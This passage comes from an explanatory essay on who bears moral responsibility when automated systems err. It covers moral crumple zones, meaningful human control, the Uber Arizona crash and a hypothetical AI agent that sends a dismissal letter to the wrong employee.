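French investigators found a combination of causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback the system gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish adds that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilots to blame.

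The pilots did have some control, since a simple manoeuvre would have saved the aircraft, so the example shows blame out of proportion to control. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses but the press did not blame the technicians who operated it. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident.

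An approval step can create a scapegoat. Suppose the company had a human assistant approve all 40 letters late on a Friday afternoon. The assistant would be the obvious person to blame, even though reviewers often miss errors and this one might have had no way to know there were two Martins. An article on AIhub adds that people in this position also regularly correct errors before they cause harm, and that others credit the AI with the resulting reliability. The assistant might have fixed a dozen wrong names that year without anyone noticing.

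### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to prevent both gaps in blame and scapegoating by changing how organisations design their systems. They adopt an account of "meaningful human control" that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. On this account, control does not require a person to be watching or steering. It requires the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules to meet two conditions:

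- Tracking: the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do. That person also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Himmelreich's definition requires the outcome to depend on an order, whereas tracking requires the system's behaviour to fit the reasons people have. A self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs could meet the tracking requirement with nobody supervising.

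Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracking to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have braked, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's plan to test unfinished technology on public roads and the state's wish to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the state both bear some moral responsibility for the death and owe the public an explanation.

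Tracing fails when the necessary abilities are spread among different people. A car company's managers may understand the technology but lack the motivation to prevent accidents, while its drivers want to prevent them but lack the skill. Tracing could fail similarly for the dismissal letter. If the agent matches people by surname and initial, its developer may know this but not that anyone uses the agent for dismissals, while the manager knows what is at stake but not how the agent matches names.

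The account is more useful for designing a system than for judging people after an accident. It also leaves open whose reasons are relevant. The company wants to cut jobs quickly, while its employees want somebody to check each letter. An agent that sends all 40 letters in a second serves only the company's interest. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their proposal as a sketch that needs further work.

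### Who should answer for the dismissal letter

How much these positions differ depends on how careful everyone was. Suppose the developer had warned that the agent sometimes confuses people with similar names, and the manager turned off the confirmation step to save time. The manager then deserves blame under nearly any of these views. Even under Matthias's argument, the manager has little excuse, having known about the danger and been able to avoid it easily.

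Suppose instead that the agent matched people by employee number, the manager tested it and read a sample of the letters, and a hidden database fault had given both Martins the same number. Matthias's argument implies that nobody is responsible. Himmelreich would say the manager must still answer for taking the risk. Kiener would extend that duty to the developer's engineers and whoever maintained the database, if their actions contributed to the error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could accept that nobody deserves blame, but would still ask whether the company had given anyone the knowledge and authority to prevent the error.

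Most of these differences would not affect what the company should do next. Somebody with authority should explain the error to the accountant and apologise. Before the next round of letters, the company should name a person to check the recipients and make sure that person understands how the agent chooses them. It should not scapegoat the assistant who clicked "approve".

The positions differ more over discipline. If the company dismissed the careful manager, Matthias would have reason to call the dismissal unjust. Himmelreich and Kiener could agree, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving punishment. But someone who believes that bad luck can make a person more blameworthy might defend the dismissal.

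They also differ over who has to explain. On Kiener's view, the accountant could be entitled to explanations from a dozen people, most of whom have never heard of the company. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach the most responsible people first, which here would probably mean starting with the manager.

The hardest disagreement is over whether it is acceptable to use a system whose errors may be nobody's fault. Matthias thinks society has little choice, because tasks such as exploring planets and controlling traffic are too complex for simpler machines. That argument does not justify using such a system to send dismissal letters, which a manager could send by hand in an afternoon.
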